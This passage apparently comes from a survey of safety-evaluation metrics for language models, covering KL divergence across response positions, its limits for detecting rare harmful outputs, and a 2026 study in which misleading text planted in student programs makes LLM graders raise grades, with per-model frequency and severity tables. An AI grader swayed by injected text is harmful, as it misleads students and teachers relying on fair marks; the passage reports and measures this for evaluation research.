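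Later work uses the same measurement to check whether new training methods affect the model deeper into its responses. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) averages the KL at each token position over all responses long enough to include that position. Its model stays far from the base model throughout responses to safety-related requests, and close to it on general ones. In *ShallowDefend* (2026), the model assesses a request before deciding whether to answer, and the KL between its aligned and unaligned versions peaks near the decision. Both versions also differ sharply from the base model from the first token on, because the base model starts answering without assessing the request. This difference reflects the format of the response rather than its safety.

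*Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) subtracts the average KL at the positions where a token appears, so that the token doesn't seem important merely because it tends to come early. *SafeSteer* (2026) computes KL only over safety-related tokens during training, because a penalty on the whole vocabulary also affects tokens that the model needs for other tasks.

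### Why the size of KL can mislead

A large KL divergence may reflect only a harmless change in wording. Suppose a model starts its answer with "Yes" with probability 0.98 and "Certainly" with probability 0.01, and a changed prompt swaps the two probabilities. The KL divergence at that token is 4.4 nats, but the answer means the same thing.

KL can be small even when an attack makes a rare harmful response much more likely. Suppose a changed prompt raises the chance of a harmful response from one in a million to 1% and leaves the relative probabilities of all other responses unchanged. The clean-to-attacked KL for the whole response is only 0.010 nats, less than a four-hundredth of the KL for the rewording. Averaged over 300 tokens, it would be about 0.00003 nats. Reversing the order raises the whole-response KL to only 0.082 nats. Yet someone who draws 100 responses now has a 63% chance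 of getting at least one harmful answer.

Pinsker's inequality implies that if the total KL is 0.010 nats, the chance of a harmful response has changed by at most about 7 percentage points. That limit is too loose to be reassuring for a rare but serious failure. KL is better suited to finding prompts and positions where the model's behaviour shifts, so that a person or a judge can read the responses there. Computing KL also requires the model's token probabilities, which a tester who sees only the text doesn't have.

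### How often a grader fails, and by how much

Errors are easier to measure when a language model outputs a number. Sahoo, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *The Compliance Paradox*, studied models that grade students' programs from 0 to 100. They added misleading text to the programs that does not affect how they run, and compared each new grade with the model's grade for the original.

They report frequency and magnitude separately. Frequency is the share of programs whose grade rises by more than 15 points, a threshold meant to exclude random variation. Magnitude is the average change in the grade. A third number, severity, triples the change if a failing program now passes, with a pass mark of 50, and caps the result at 100. Their example has four programs:

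| Original grade | Grade after the attack | Change | Rise of more than 15? | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | 95 | +10 | No | 10 |
| 30 | 90 | +60 | Yes | 100 |
| 45 | 65 | +20 | Yes | 60 |
| 20 | 20 | 0 | No | 0 |
| **All four** | | **+22.5 on average** | **50%** | **42.5 on average** |

The paper's "score divergence" is the average change in marks, not a KL divergence. KL would need the probabilities behind the grades, because the models ran at temperature zero and gave each program a single grade. The KL divergence between two different grades, each with probability 1, is infinite.

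The separate numbers can rank models differently. These are the results for one of the 17 attacks, averaged over four programming languages.

| Grading model | Grades raised by more than 15 points | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97.1% | 48.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 95.8% | 51.0 |
| Qwen3 235B | 89.0% | 30.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 83.6% | 42.9 |
| GPT-5 | 71.6% | 28.3 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 29.5% | 0.6 |

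Gemini 2.5 Flash failed less often than Qwen3, but its failures did more damage by this measure. GPT-5 Mini's average severity looks negligible, but the frequency shows that the attack raised almost a third of its grades by more than 15 points. Those rises alone should add at least 4.4 to the severity. If the paper applied its formula as printed, the model's other grades must have fallen by more than 5 points on average, cancelling out the rises.

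All three metrics use the model's own grade for the original program as the baseline, so they measure how much the grade changed, not whether it was right. Sahoo and colleagues compared 500 of the original grades with those of human experts and found a correlation of 0.92. This supports the models' ranking of the programs, but the correlation would be just as high if a model gave every program 20 points too many. This matters because the severity score depends on which programs deserved to fail.
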